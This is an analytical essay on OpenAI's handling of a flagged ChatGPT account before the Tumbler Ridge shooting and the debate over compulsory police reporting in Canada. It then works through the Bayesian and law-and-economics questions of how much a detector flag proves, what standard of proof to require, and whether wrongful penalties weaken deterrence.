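On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

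OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Israel National News. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

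O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a police referral. The classifier and the review for policy violations had both worked, and the miss came at the last and highest threshold, the one for police referral.

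The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI's system for detecting returning violators failed to find her second account. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

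It is uncertain whether an earlier report would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have prompted them to act again, or it might have added little to what they knew.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that a case can qualify for referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account if it discovered it today. The company had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the work probably started before the shooting. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standard, but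 the company did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out, it gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the effect of the new criteria is unclear. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* story, describes one referral from that year. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. When local police visited the woman, she had saved many of his harassing and threatening messages, so they could check the chats against evidence that OpenAI did not have. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation, but the court withheld a formal finding of guilt.

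British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the company's reviewers recommended referring Van Rootselaar to the RCMP and that its leaders refused. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history.

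### Should the law require police reports?

Canada had not made such reports compulsory by early December 2026. The federal government's proposed *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would instead require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they make. The maximum fine for an offence would be 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to a summary by the law firm Torys, *Bill C-34* (2026).

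British Columbia had asked for the Safe Social Media Act to include a duty to report violent content, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill would let the government prescribe further measures for users who express violent intentions, and this power might be broad enough to include police reports. The bill is still before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

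In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues against requiring companies to report users to the police, because it would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. If the standard for reporting were too low, innocent users could face police investigations "or worse". The reasoning behind such a duty could also extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make.

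If a reporting law punished a company for failing to report a killer but not for reporting an innocent user, the company's safest policy would be to report almost anyone who seemed suspicious. An *Epoch Times* article similarly argues that the existing bill's vague duties and large fines give companies a strong incentive to over-comply.

Supporters of regulation reply that companies already read flagged conversations and decide whom to report. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, point out that in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's leaders made that decision under an internal threshold. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC argues that age limits would not solve this problem, because they do not specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. CIPPIC also describes reported talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,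 about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would take some of the judgment away from the company without requiring it to report every flag, but more people would read private chats.

The reply is persuasive about who should set the threshold, but it does not establish how low the threshold should be. To decide that, lawmakers would need to know how many reports concern real threats. Bill C-34 would require companies to tell the regulator how many times they notified police, which agencies were involved and the circumstances, but it does not expressly require them to report what the police found.

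## What does a flag prove, and how much proof should a penalty need?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that a flagged person broke the rule. It combines the base rate b with the detector's two error rates:

P(guilty given a flag) = b(1 − β) / [b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both violations and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that are flagged. In the first section's example, 1,000 of 10,000 submissions broke the rule, and the detector flagged 900 of those 1,000 along with 90 compliant submissions. The probability of guilt given a flag is therefore 900/990, or 91%.

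Suppose instead that only 100 of the 10,000 submissions break the rule. The same detector flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 compliant submissions, so the probability that a flagged author is guilty is 90/189, or 48%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% brings that probability back to 90% if the detector still catches 90% of violations, but doing both requires better evidence. If the enforcer reaches 0.1% only by raising the old detector's threshold, the detector catches about 70 violations instead of 90, and the probability is 88%.

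An enforcer who knows α and β can estimate the base rate from the share of submissions that the detector flags, F:

b = (F − α) / (1 − β − α)

In the original example F is 9.9%, so the estimated base rate is (0.099 − 0.01)/0.89, or 10%. The estimate is more sensitive to errors in α when violations are rare. If F is 1.9% and the true α is 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimated base rate falls from 1% to less than 0.5%.

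### When a rule works

A rule that deters well lowers the base rate, and so makes each remaining flag less trustworthy. With the same detector and 10,000 submissions:

| Violations | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Probability of guilt given a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes. They make up a larger share because the correct flags disappear.

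The share of accusations that are correct is therefore a poor measure of how well enforcement works. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines a town where the police ticket cars at random and the court upholds or dismisses each ticket by coin toss. Paying the meter doesn't protect drivers from a penalty, so nobody pays, and everyone penalised is guilty. A system that deterred almost everyone would do badly on the same measure, because nearly all the people it penalised would be innocent.

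Friedman and Wickelgren (2006) argue in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence* that if jurors take the base rate into account and their evidence is imperfect, crime cannot fall below a certain floor, however large the penalty. Suppose that a university uses the detector in the example and penalises a flagged student only if the probability of guilt is at least 91%. Once the violation rate falls below 10%, a flag no longer meets that standard, so the university stops penalising and cheating becomes attractive again. A harsher penalty can't help, because the university isn't imposing it. Better evidence would lower the floor, to about 1.1% if the false positive rate were 0.1% and the detection rate stayed the same.

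The university could avoid the floor by fixing its threshold in advance and applying it however rare cheating became, but it would then be penalising people it knew were probably innocent.

### Strong flags and borderline flags

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability that a violator would produce the evidence, divided by the probability that a complier would. For a flag it is (1 − β)/α, which here is 0.90/0.01, or 90. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

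odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With 10% violators, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives 10 to 1, which is the same 91%.

That figure is an average over all flagged submissions, which differ widely. In the bell-curve model from the first section, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(dx − d²/2), where d is 3.61. A submission that just reaches the threshold of 2.33 has a likelihood ratio of 6.7, so its probability of guilt is 42%. A submission that scores 3.61, the average for violators, has a likelihood ratio of about 680 and a probability of guilt of 99%. An institution that knows only that both were flagged will treat the two authors alike, although the first is probably innocent.

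### Combining evidence

If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two detectors are independent in this sense if, among compliers and among violators alike, a flag from one doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 90, have a combined ratio of 8,100, which raises the probability of guilt from a base rate of 1% to about 99%.

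Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If two detectors have learned to associate formal, uniform prose with AI, an author who writes that way will get two flags for the same reason. The table shows how much these shared mistakes matter when 100 of 10,000 submissions break the rule.

| Second detector | Violators flagged by both | Compliers flagged by both | Probability of guilt |
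|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the first | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Repeats half of the first one's wrong flags | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Gives the same result as the first every time | 90 | 99 | 48% |

An institution can measure the overlap by running both detectors on old essays that people are known to have written themselves. If each detector flags 100 of 10,000 essays and their errors are independent, about one essay should get both flags. Fifty would put the institution in the second row. Detectors that work in different ways may overlap less. For example, Visokay and colleagues found that a trained classifier and a predictability measure made errors on different kinds of website.

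The institution also has to account for any detectors that did not flag the essay. If an accuser tries five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags a human-written essay is 4.9%.

A different kind of evidence usually adds more than another detector. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital-deception publication Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is "probably a pretty solid tool" at scale but that he is extremely worried about its use in individual cases. An editor who suspects a reporter could try several detectors, he said, but only as part of an investigation. The editor could also compare the reporter's older articles, ask how the reporter wrote the piece and look at the document's history. A detailed history of drafts depends little on the style that may have misled the detector, so the editor can use it to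 correct the detector's mistake.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. In the example, it lowers the probability of guilt from 10% to 1.1%, assuming that violators don't exploit the detector's weaknesses. Mantzarlis built 588 AI texts around weaknesses he had found in Pangram, such as rhyme, repetition and archaic language, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. If a violator evaded detection that often, the absence of a flag would lower the probability of guilt only from 10% to about 9%.

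### Deriving a standard of proof from costs

The probability of guilt doesn't settle whether to penalise, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let C₁ be the cost of a wrongful penalty, C₂ the cost of a wrongful acquittal, and p the probability of guilt. Penalising has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and acquitting has an expected cost of pC₂. Penalising is the cheaper choice when

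p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard is 50%. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If that means a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed one, the standard is 10/11, or 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides a thousand to one (Nicita and Rizzolli, *In Dubio Pro Reo*, 2013).

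| How many times worse a wrongful penalty is | Standard of proof | Likelihood ratio needed, 10% violators | Likelihood ratio needed, 1% violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 | 297 |
| 10 (Blackstone) | 91% | 90 | 990 |
| 100 (Franklin) | 99% | 900 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 (Maimonides) | 99.9% | 9,000 | 99,000 |

The detector's flag, with a likelihood ratio of 90, exactly meets Blackstone's standard when 10% of submissions break the rule, but fails even the weakest standard in the table when only 1% do.

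American law has standards close to three of these. Civil courts usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means a probability above 50%. In a survey of federal judges that Kaplow cites, the average judge put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90%.

An enforcer who can see the exact scores should apply the standard to each case rather than to the average flag. In the bell-curve model with 10% violators, the probability that a submission is a violation reaches 91% only at a score of about 3.05. With that threshold, the enforcer would wrongly penalise about 10 compliers instead of 90, but miss about 290 violators instead of 100.

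Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, read this way, compares how bad the two mistakes are and doesn't predict how many of each will occur. The original threshold lets 100 violators escape and wrongly flags 90 compliers, a ratio of about 1.1 to one. At the stricter threshold, the ratio is about 28 to one.

Choosing the costs is difficult. People often argue that serious accusations need stronger proof because more is at stake for the accused. Kaplow replies that more may also be at stake in letting the guilty go, and that multiplying C₁ and C₂ by the same number leaves the standard unchanged. He cites the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought the question was whether citizens had more to fear from the errors of the courts or from the crimes that acquittals would encourage.

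A milder response lowers C₁, and so lowers the standard of proof. For example, ProudlyHuman, a service that certifies work as human-made, combines several detectors and refuses its label if the result passes a threshold. It tells the applicant only that it "could not confirm" human authorship, and allows an appeal.

### Should the standard depend on the probability of guilt at all?

The cost formula is used to decide the case at hand and takes people's behaviour as given. Kaplow argues that a legal system should choose its standard of proof based on how it will change what people do. A lower standard deters more violations, but it also discourages more permitted activity, because people give up things that might look like violations. The best standard balances the two effects.

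Kaplow breaks each effect into three factors that are multiplied together. For the deterrence benefit of a slightly lower standard of proof, they are the increase in a violator's expected penalty, the concentration of people for whom that increase is decisive, and the net gain from preventing each violation. The net gain is the harm to others minus the violator's benefit. For the loss from chilling, the first two factors are the same but apply to people considering a permitted act, and the third is the value of the act to the person who gives it up.

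In one of his examples, a lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If the act does 300 of harm, preventing it is worth about 195 after subtracting that lost gain. The lower standard also raises the expected penalty for a similar-looking permitted act from 10 to 12, and each person who gives up that act as a result loses about 11. On these numbers, the lower standard is worthwhile unless it discourages about 18 or more people from the permitted act for every one it deters from the harmful act.

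This calculation does not include the probability that a particular defendant is guilty, so the best standard can correspond to any probability of guilt. If a violation would be disastrous and few permitted activities resemble it, Kaplow's reasoning supports penalties on quite weak evidence. If the violation does little harm and many innocent people look guilty, the evidence might have to be so strong that enforcers hardly ever penalise anyone.

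A stricter standard can also increase the number of wrongful penalties. Suppose a university permits grammar software but bans chatbots, and only essays edited with the software risk a wrong flag. With a false positive rate of 5%, perhaps only 1,000 students are willing to use the software, and 50 are wrongly flagged. If the university cuts the rate to 1% and another 7,000 students start using the software, the number of wrong flags rises to 80. Kaplow would probably call this an improvement, since each student runs a lower risk and 7,000 more benefit from the software, though an administrator who counted only wrongful accusations would think things had got worse.

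Kaplow concedes that the information his method needs is hard to get. Few institutions know how many people are close to cheating, or how many avoid a permitted tool out of fear. But he argues that a standard based on the probability of guilt needs nearly the same information, because the base rate depends on how people respond to the standard. This is true for an institution designing a new system, but one that already runs a detector can estimate its current base rate from the flags, as above, without knowing anything about motives.

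Kaplow's argument is also about penalties for past acts. For decisions about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence, he favours something much closer to the cost formula, with the probabilities weighted by the harms and benefits of each outcome. An AI company that suspends an account is often both punishing what the user did and trying to prevent what the user might do next, and these two purposes may call for different amounts of evidence.

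### The cost of punishment

Kaplow's basic model treats a fine as costless to society because what one party loses, another gains. Many penalties for breaking AI rules have no such offsetting gain. For example, when a conference rejects a sound paper because of how its author wrote a review, nobody receives what the author loses.

Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, use such costs to justify a high standard of proof without assuming that punishing the innocent is morally worse than acquitting the guilty. They start from a model in which wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, so the threshold that deters best is the one that minimises the sum of the error rates, α + β. In the bell-curve model, the two curves cross at this threshold, a score of about 1.8, where both error rates are 3.6%.

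Wrongful convictions add to the cost of punishment, while wrongful acquittals reduce it. Raising the threshold slightly above the level that deters best reduces the number of punishments but hardly weakens deterrence, because the sum of the error rates, α + β, changes very slowly near its minimum. The best threshold overall is therefore somewhat higher than the one that deters best. Raising the threshold from 1.8 to 2.0 increases α + β only from 7.1% to 7.6%, while the share of compliers who are wrongly penalised falls from 3.6% to 2.3%.

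Kaplow had considered the argument that costly penalties favour a higher standard of proof, and found it inconclusive. Under a higher standard, more people commit harmful acts and more people do permitted ones, so more cases reach the enforcer and the total number of penalties might rise. The two models reach different conclusions largely because they give people who comply different options. In Rizzolli and Saraceno's model, everyone faces the same chance of scrutiny and nobody can avoid it by giving something up, as with a student who has to submit essays. In Kaplow's model, people can avoid scrutiny by giving up a permitted act, as with a researcher who decides not to ask a chatbot about toxins. The case for a higher standard is stronger when the people under scrutiny can't opt out.

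National legal systems may differ in how they weigh deterrence against avoiding errors. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof may provide the strongest incentives to behave well, while civil-law countries use a higher standard and accept somewhat weaker incentives to avoid errors.

### Is a detector score evidence about the person?

Evidence can make guilt very probable and still seem like the wrong kind of proof. In the standard example, the gatecrasher case, a thousand people attend a stadium event, and only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, so the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99%. Most people would refuse to convict him on that basis, yet would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were misleading 1% of the time.

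Courts often share this reluctance. Enoch and Fisher (2015) observe in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts may exclude statistical evidence even when it is as probative as evidence about the individual. But in *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeal court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

The philosopher Judith Thomson noticed in 1986 that the puzzle resembles a lottery. Someone with one ticket in a million can be almost certain that it lost, but doesn't know this until the result is out. According to *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), she set her discussion within a causal theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it has the right causal connection to the fact. John's climb over the fence would cause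 the video, but not the presence of the other 989 gatecrashers.

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory and propose a test of sensitivity instead. A finding of guilt is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it if the accused had been innocent. The video passes this test because an innocent John would probably not appear on it, but the attendance figures fail because they would be practically the same if John had bought a ticket.

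They don't think this alone gives the law a reason to exclude statistics. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first a kind of fetishism. Their own reason for caution is about incentives and builds on the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If the court will convict everyone at the stadium, buying a ticket won't protect John, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

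This argument has limits, some of which Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. It seems to count equally against evidence of motive, which courts accept. It is also weaker when someone knows that no crime will happen unless they commit it, because if they don't, there will be nothing to accuse them of. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that what matters in law is "safety", which philosophers usually take to mean that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre defend sensitivity against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). A more radical reply is that the distinction between statistical and individual evidence is an illusion, because the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time is statistical too. Enoch and colleagues agree that calling one kind of evidence "about the individual" only renames the problem.

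A detector score passes the sensitivity test for most authors. If a student had written her essay herself, the words would have been different and the score would probably have been low. Like a DNA match, the score has an error rate but depends on what the accused did, unlike the attendance figures at the stadium.

A detector's average false positive rate does not apply to an author whose natural style resembles AI output. Suppose that the detector flags 45% of what she writes unaided and 90% of what a chatbot writes for her. A flag on her work then has a likelihood ratio of 2, instead of the 90 implied by an average false positive rate of 1%. It raises the probability that a chatbot wrote the work from a base rate of 10% to only 18%.

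Enoch and colleagues discuss another test, based on the philosopher Martin Smith's idea that when individual evidence misleads us, something needs explaining, whereas an error based on statistics is just bad luck. If a reviewer's text contained both of ICML's randomly chosen phrases and the reviewer had never used an LLM, everyone would want to know how the phrases got there. But a vendor whose detector wrongly flags one essay in a hundred can say that such errors are expected. By this test, the planted phrases are closer to the video, and an unexplained detector score is closer to the attendance figures.

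The base rate is evidence about a class, not about an individual student. A flag of strength 90 means a 91% probability of guilt in a course where 10% of students cheat and 48% in a course where 1% do, although a student in the first course has no control over her classmates. For this kind of reason, some legal scholars would have courts ignore base rates. Kaplow compares ignoring them to choosing the larger of two rectangles without looking at their lengths. It would also hurt the students it was meant to protect, because in practice it means treating guilt and innocence as equally likely beforehand, and the same flag would then imply a 99% probability of guilt in both courses.

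A university could instead use the base rate once, to set a single threshold for everyone under the rule, and refuse to lower it for students in courses or groups with a worse record. It would lose some accuracy, but it would not penalize any student on less evidence because of what other students had done.

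## Do wrongful penalties weaken deterrence?

Wrongful penalties usually weaken deterrence, because a rule that sometimes punishes people who obey it gives them less reason to obey. In the simplest economic model, adding a percentage point to the false positive rate weakens deterrence exactly as much as adding one to the miss rate. Laboratory experiments have also found that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, but results are mixed on whether they do so more than missed violations. The two main complications are that some errors concern who committed a violation, and that people can often lower their own risk of a wrongful penalty by being more cautious than the rule requires.

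### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty it might bring. Let g be the gain from a violation and f the severity of the penalty, both in money, and suppose that the enforcer penalises everyone it flags. A violator then pays f with probability 1 − β. If compliers never paid, a risk-neutral person (one who cares only about the average outcome) would obey when

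(1 − β)f > g

In 1986 Ivan Png added the risk to compliers, who pay f with probability α. For someone who starts with wealth w, the average outcomes are

complying: w − αf

violating: w + g − (1 − β)f

Complying pays better when

f × (1 − α − β) > g, or equivalently f > g / (1 − α − β)

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, give an example with a $50 fine. If the police catch half of all offenders, an offender's expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from the offense. If 10% of innocent people are also fined, an innocent person's expected fine is $5, so the penalty deters only those who would gain less than $20.

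For the hypothetical detector in the earlier sections, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.10, the penalty must exceed 1.12g. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.50, it must exceed 2.22g. A very inaccurate detector makes deterrence almost impossible. The free classifier RoBERTa wrongly flagged 95% of human-written passages, so even if it caught every AI-written one, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain.

The quantity 1 − α − β is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Medical researchers call it Youden's J and use it to rate diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags compliers as often as violators. No penalty based on a detector with a J of 0 can deter anyone.

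In the bell-curve model from the first section, J changes with the threshold as follows:

| Threshold t | α | β | J | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 1.08g |
| 1.80 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 1.08g |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 1.12g |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 30% | 70% | 1.43g |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 87% | 13% | about 8g |

For a given penalty, deterrence is strongest at the threshold with the highest J, where the two curves from the last section cross. This threshold requires much weaker evidence than one chosen to keep false positives very rare, and it is hard to defend to the people flagged, because a complier and a violator are equally likely to score right at it. If 10% of a group are violators, someone with that score has a 90% chance of being innocent.

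Better evidence greatly reduces this conflict. Under the strictest cap on false positives in Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's results give a J of about 99% for most models' text. An institution with a detector that good could protect compliers and lose almost no deterrence. But J is below 4% against violators who use the disguising software that Karr and colleagues tested, and the penalty would have to exceed 25g to deter them.

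Png's result is about error rates. With 9,000 compliers and 1,000 violators, raising α by one percentage point adds 90 wrongful penalties, while raising β by one point adds only 10 misses. These increases weaken deterrence equally, so each miss weakens it as much as nine wrongful penalties. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) describes convicting one more innocent person as being as harmful as acquitting one more guilty person, but that is true only if there are as many innocent people as guilty ones.

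### When the two errors weigh differently

Most people are risk-averse, and losing €10 hurts them more when they have little money. Rizzolli and Stanca show that this makes wrongful penalties worse for deterrence than missed violations. A wrongful penalty of f reduces a complier's wealth from w to w − f. A violator who gains g and escapes the penalty has w + g instead of w + g − f. Both errors change wealth by f, but the change matters less to the violator, who is richer by g.

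For example, suppose someone starts with €10, the gain from a violation and the fine are also €10 each, and their satisfaction is the square root of their money. A wrongful fine lowers their satisfaction by √10 − √0, or 3.16 units. Escaping a deserved fine raises it by only √20 − √10, or 1.31 units.

Nicita and Rizzolli find that this difference disappears when the gain isn't money, because the violation then doesn't make the violator richer. A student's use of a chatbot to save a weekend's work is closer to this case than to theft, because the student gains time.

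People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Nicita and Rizzolli model this with a standard formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices between gambles. According to that formula, someone with a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty acts as if the chance were about 9%. If students react to detectors in the same way, a low false positive rate will reassure them less than it should.

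Png's result also assumes that innocent and guilty people receive the same penalty. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, argues that judges who are unsure of a defendant's guilt may convict but choose a lighter sentence. He found that Americans whom the courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. Exonerated people may not be typical of all innocent people in prison, but a smaller penalty for compliers does weaken deterrence less.

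The result also depends on whom the enforcer checks. Henrik Lando and Murat Mungan argue in *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* that a court is generally less likely to examine someone who has done nothing wrong. If an enforcer investigates every violator but only one complier in ten, then raising the rate of wrongful penalties in its investigations by one percentage point raises a complier's risk of being penalized by only a tenth of a point. Wrongful penalties therefore weaken deterrence less when a regulator acts on tips or incidents, but this doesn't apply when a university runs every essay through a detector.

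### Laboratory evidence

Researchers can't easily test these predictions with crime statistics, because the statistics don't separate correct convictions from wrongful ones. In an experiment, they can set both error rates.

Rizzolli and Stanca had students in Milan play a theft game. Each student had €10 and could steal another €10 from an anonymous partner. The fine was €10, and thieves who paid it kept the stolen money, so without errors, theft and honesty earned the same amount. In the first study, 48 students played every version of the game. In the second, 144 new students each made a single decision.

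| Honest players fined | Thieves who escaped | Stole in study 1 | Stole in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% | Not run |
| A quarter | A quarter | 77% | Not run |
| None | Half | 81% | 75% |
| Half | None | 87% | 92% |

J was 50% in all three versions with errors, and stealing paid €5 more than honesty on average. Both types of error greatly increased theft, wrongful fines more so than escapes. The gap between them was small and only marginally significant in study 1, but it was statistically significant in study 2, where 33 of 36 students stole under wrongful fines and 27 of 36 stole when half the thieves escaped.

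The gap could have come from ordinary risk aversion or from a special dislike of punishing the innocent. To separate the two, Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money players started with. In the original version with escapes, an honest player finished with €10 and a thief with €10 or €20. Stealing therefore offered a 50% chance of moving from €10 to €20. In the version with wrongful fines, a thief finished with €10 and an honest player with nothing or €10, so stealing removed a 50% chance of finishing with nothing. A risk-averse player values removing that risk more than gaining the same chance of an extra €10.

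The control versions swapped these stakes. Some players faced a game in which half the thieves escaped, but they started with nothing, so stealing gave them an even chance of moving from €0 to €10. In study 2, 94% of them stole. Others faced wrongful fines but started with €20, so they stood to end up with either €10 or €20, and only 78% of them stole. The theft rate varied with how much money players stood to have, whichever error caused the risk. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore found no sign that players especially disliked wrongful fines.

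The players' strong risk aversion over €10 is a little odd, since most students own more than that. They probably thought about the experiment's money separately from their other money. People who face a serious penalty such as expulsion might weigh the risks differently.

Later experiments give conflicting results on the gap. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Each member of a group of five had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. Every point in the fund returned 0.3 points to each member, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor 0.7 points worse off. The experimenters fined players either 0.6 or 0.8 points for each point they kept. The larger fine made contributing more profitable than keeping points, and with no errors it raised the average contribution to 17.3 points.

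Markussen and colleagues then gave either error a probability of 25% or 50%, enough to make even the larger fine too weak to deter in theory. Contributions fell by 23% to 42%. The two errors had about the same effect in three of the four combinations of fine and error rate. With the larger fine and 50% errors, contributions were 1.7 points lower under wrongful fines than under the other error. A strictly selfish player would have contributed nothing in any of these games, so the deterrence condition predicted the direction of the change much better than its size.

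In nearly every version, players earned less under error-prone fines than in the first round, which had no fines. The error rates were very high, though, and players had no chance to gain experience with them.

Among the same students, 58% of those asked called a wrongful fine "unfair" or "very unfair", compared with 45% for a missed one. But when the students could pay to replace wrongful fines with missed ones, they offered no more than the change was worth to them in money.

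Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, did not reproduce the original gap. They compared two procedures with the same J of 40%. The severe one penalised 90% of thieves and 50% of honest players, and the lenient one penalised 50% of thieves and 10% of honest players. Some of the 146 participants risked a fine, and others risked the tedious task of moving 96 sliders on a screen. The fines were set at what each participant would pay to avoid the task.

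| Penalty | Stole with no penalty | Stole under the lenient procedure | Stole under the severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Tedious task | 75% | 63% | 49% |

The two procedures deterred theft equally well when the penalty was a fine, as Png's model predicts. When the penalty was the task, the severe procedure deterred more people, even though it punished half of those who were honest. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that a severe procedure shows stronger disapproval of theft, but they did not test this directly. The players who still stole under the severe procedure also took slightly more, so the average amount stolen fell less than the number of thieves did.

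Together, the experiments give good evidence that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, and little reason to weight them differently from missed violations. The experiments are an imperfect guide to AI rules, because the players knew the exact error rates, those rates were far higher than a good detector's, and honest players could do nothing to reduce their risk of being penalized.

### Mistaken identity

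Lando (2006) argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that Png's result does not apply when the enforcer blames the wrong person. He distinguishes mistakes about an act from mistakes about identity. If a speed camera overstates a car's speed, it may penalise a driver who kept to the limit. If the camera misreads a number plate, it may send a fine to someone who was not there, whether or not that person ever speeds.

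Let m be the chance of being penalized for someone else's violation. A complier's expected penalty is mf, and a violator's is (1 − β)f + mf. The difference is (1 − β)f, which doesn't depend on m, so this risk makes everyone worse off but doesn't make violation more attractive.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that each mistake of identity also lets a guilty person go free. In their example of a $50 fine, these mistakes reduce the chance of catching an offender from 50% to 40%. The fine then deters only people who would gain less than $20, as it did when innocent people had a 10% risk of being fined.

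The disagreement is about whether the real offender would have been caught without the wrongful conviction. Lando had already accepted in a 2004 draft that a wrongful conviction may end an investigation, but he expected the effect to be small because many of those investigations would have failed anyway. He assumed that courts convict the wrong person for 10% of offences, a rate he considered very high, and that 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender. On these assumptions, wrongful convictions lower the detection rate by only three percentage points.

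Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users break a rule, and the enforcer blames the wrong user for 100 of the violations. On Lando's assumptions, β rises by three points. That is a small increase, but if the enforcer had instead misread 100 innocent acts as violations, α would have risen by only 100/9,000, or 1.1 points. Identity errors can therefore weaken deterrence more than the same number of mistakes about acts, although for a different reason than the one Png gave.

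Lando also points out that police who close one case can work on another, so they may catch a different offender instead. This matters less for automated enforcement, because closing a case saves little staff time.

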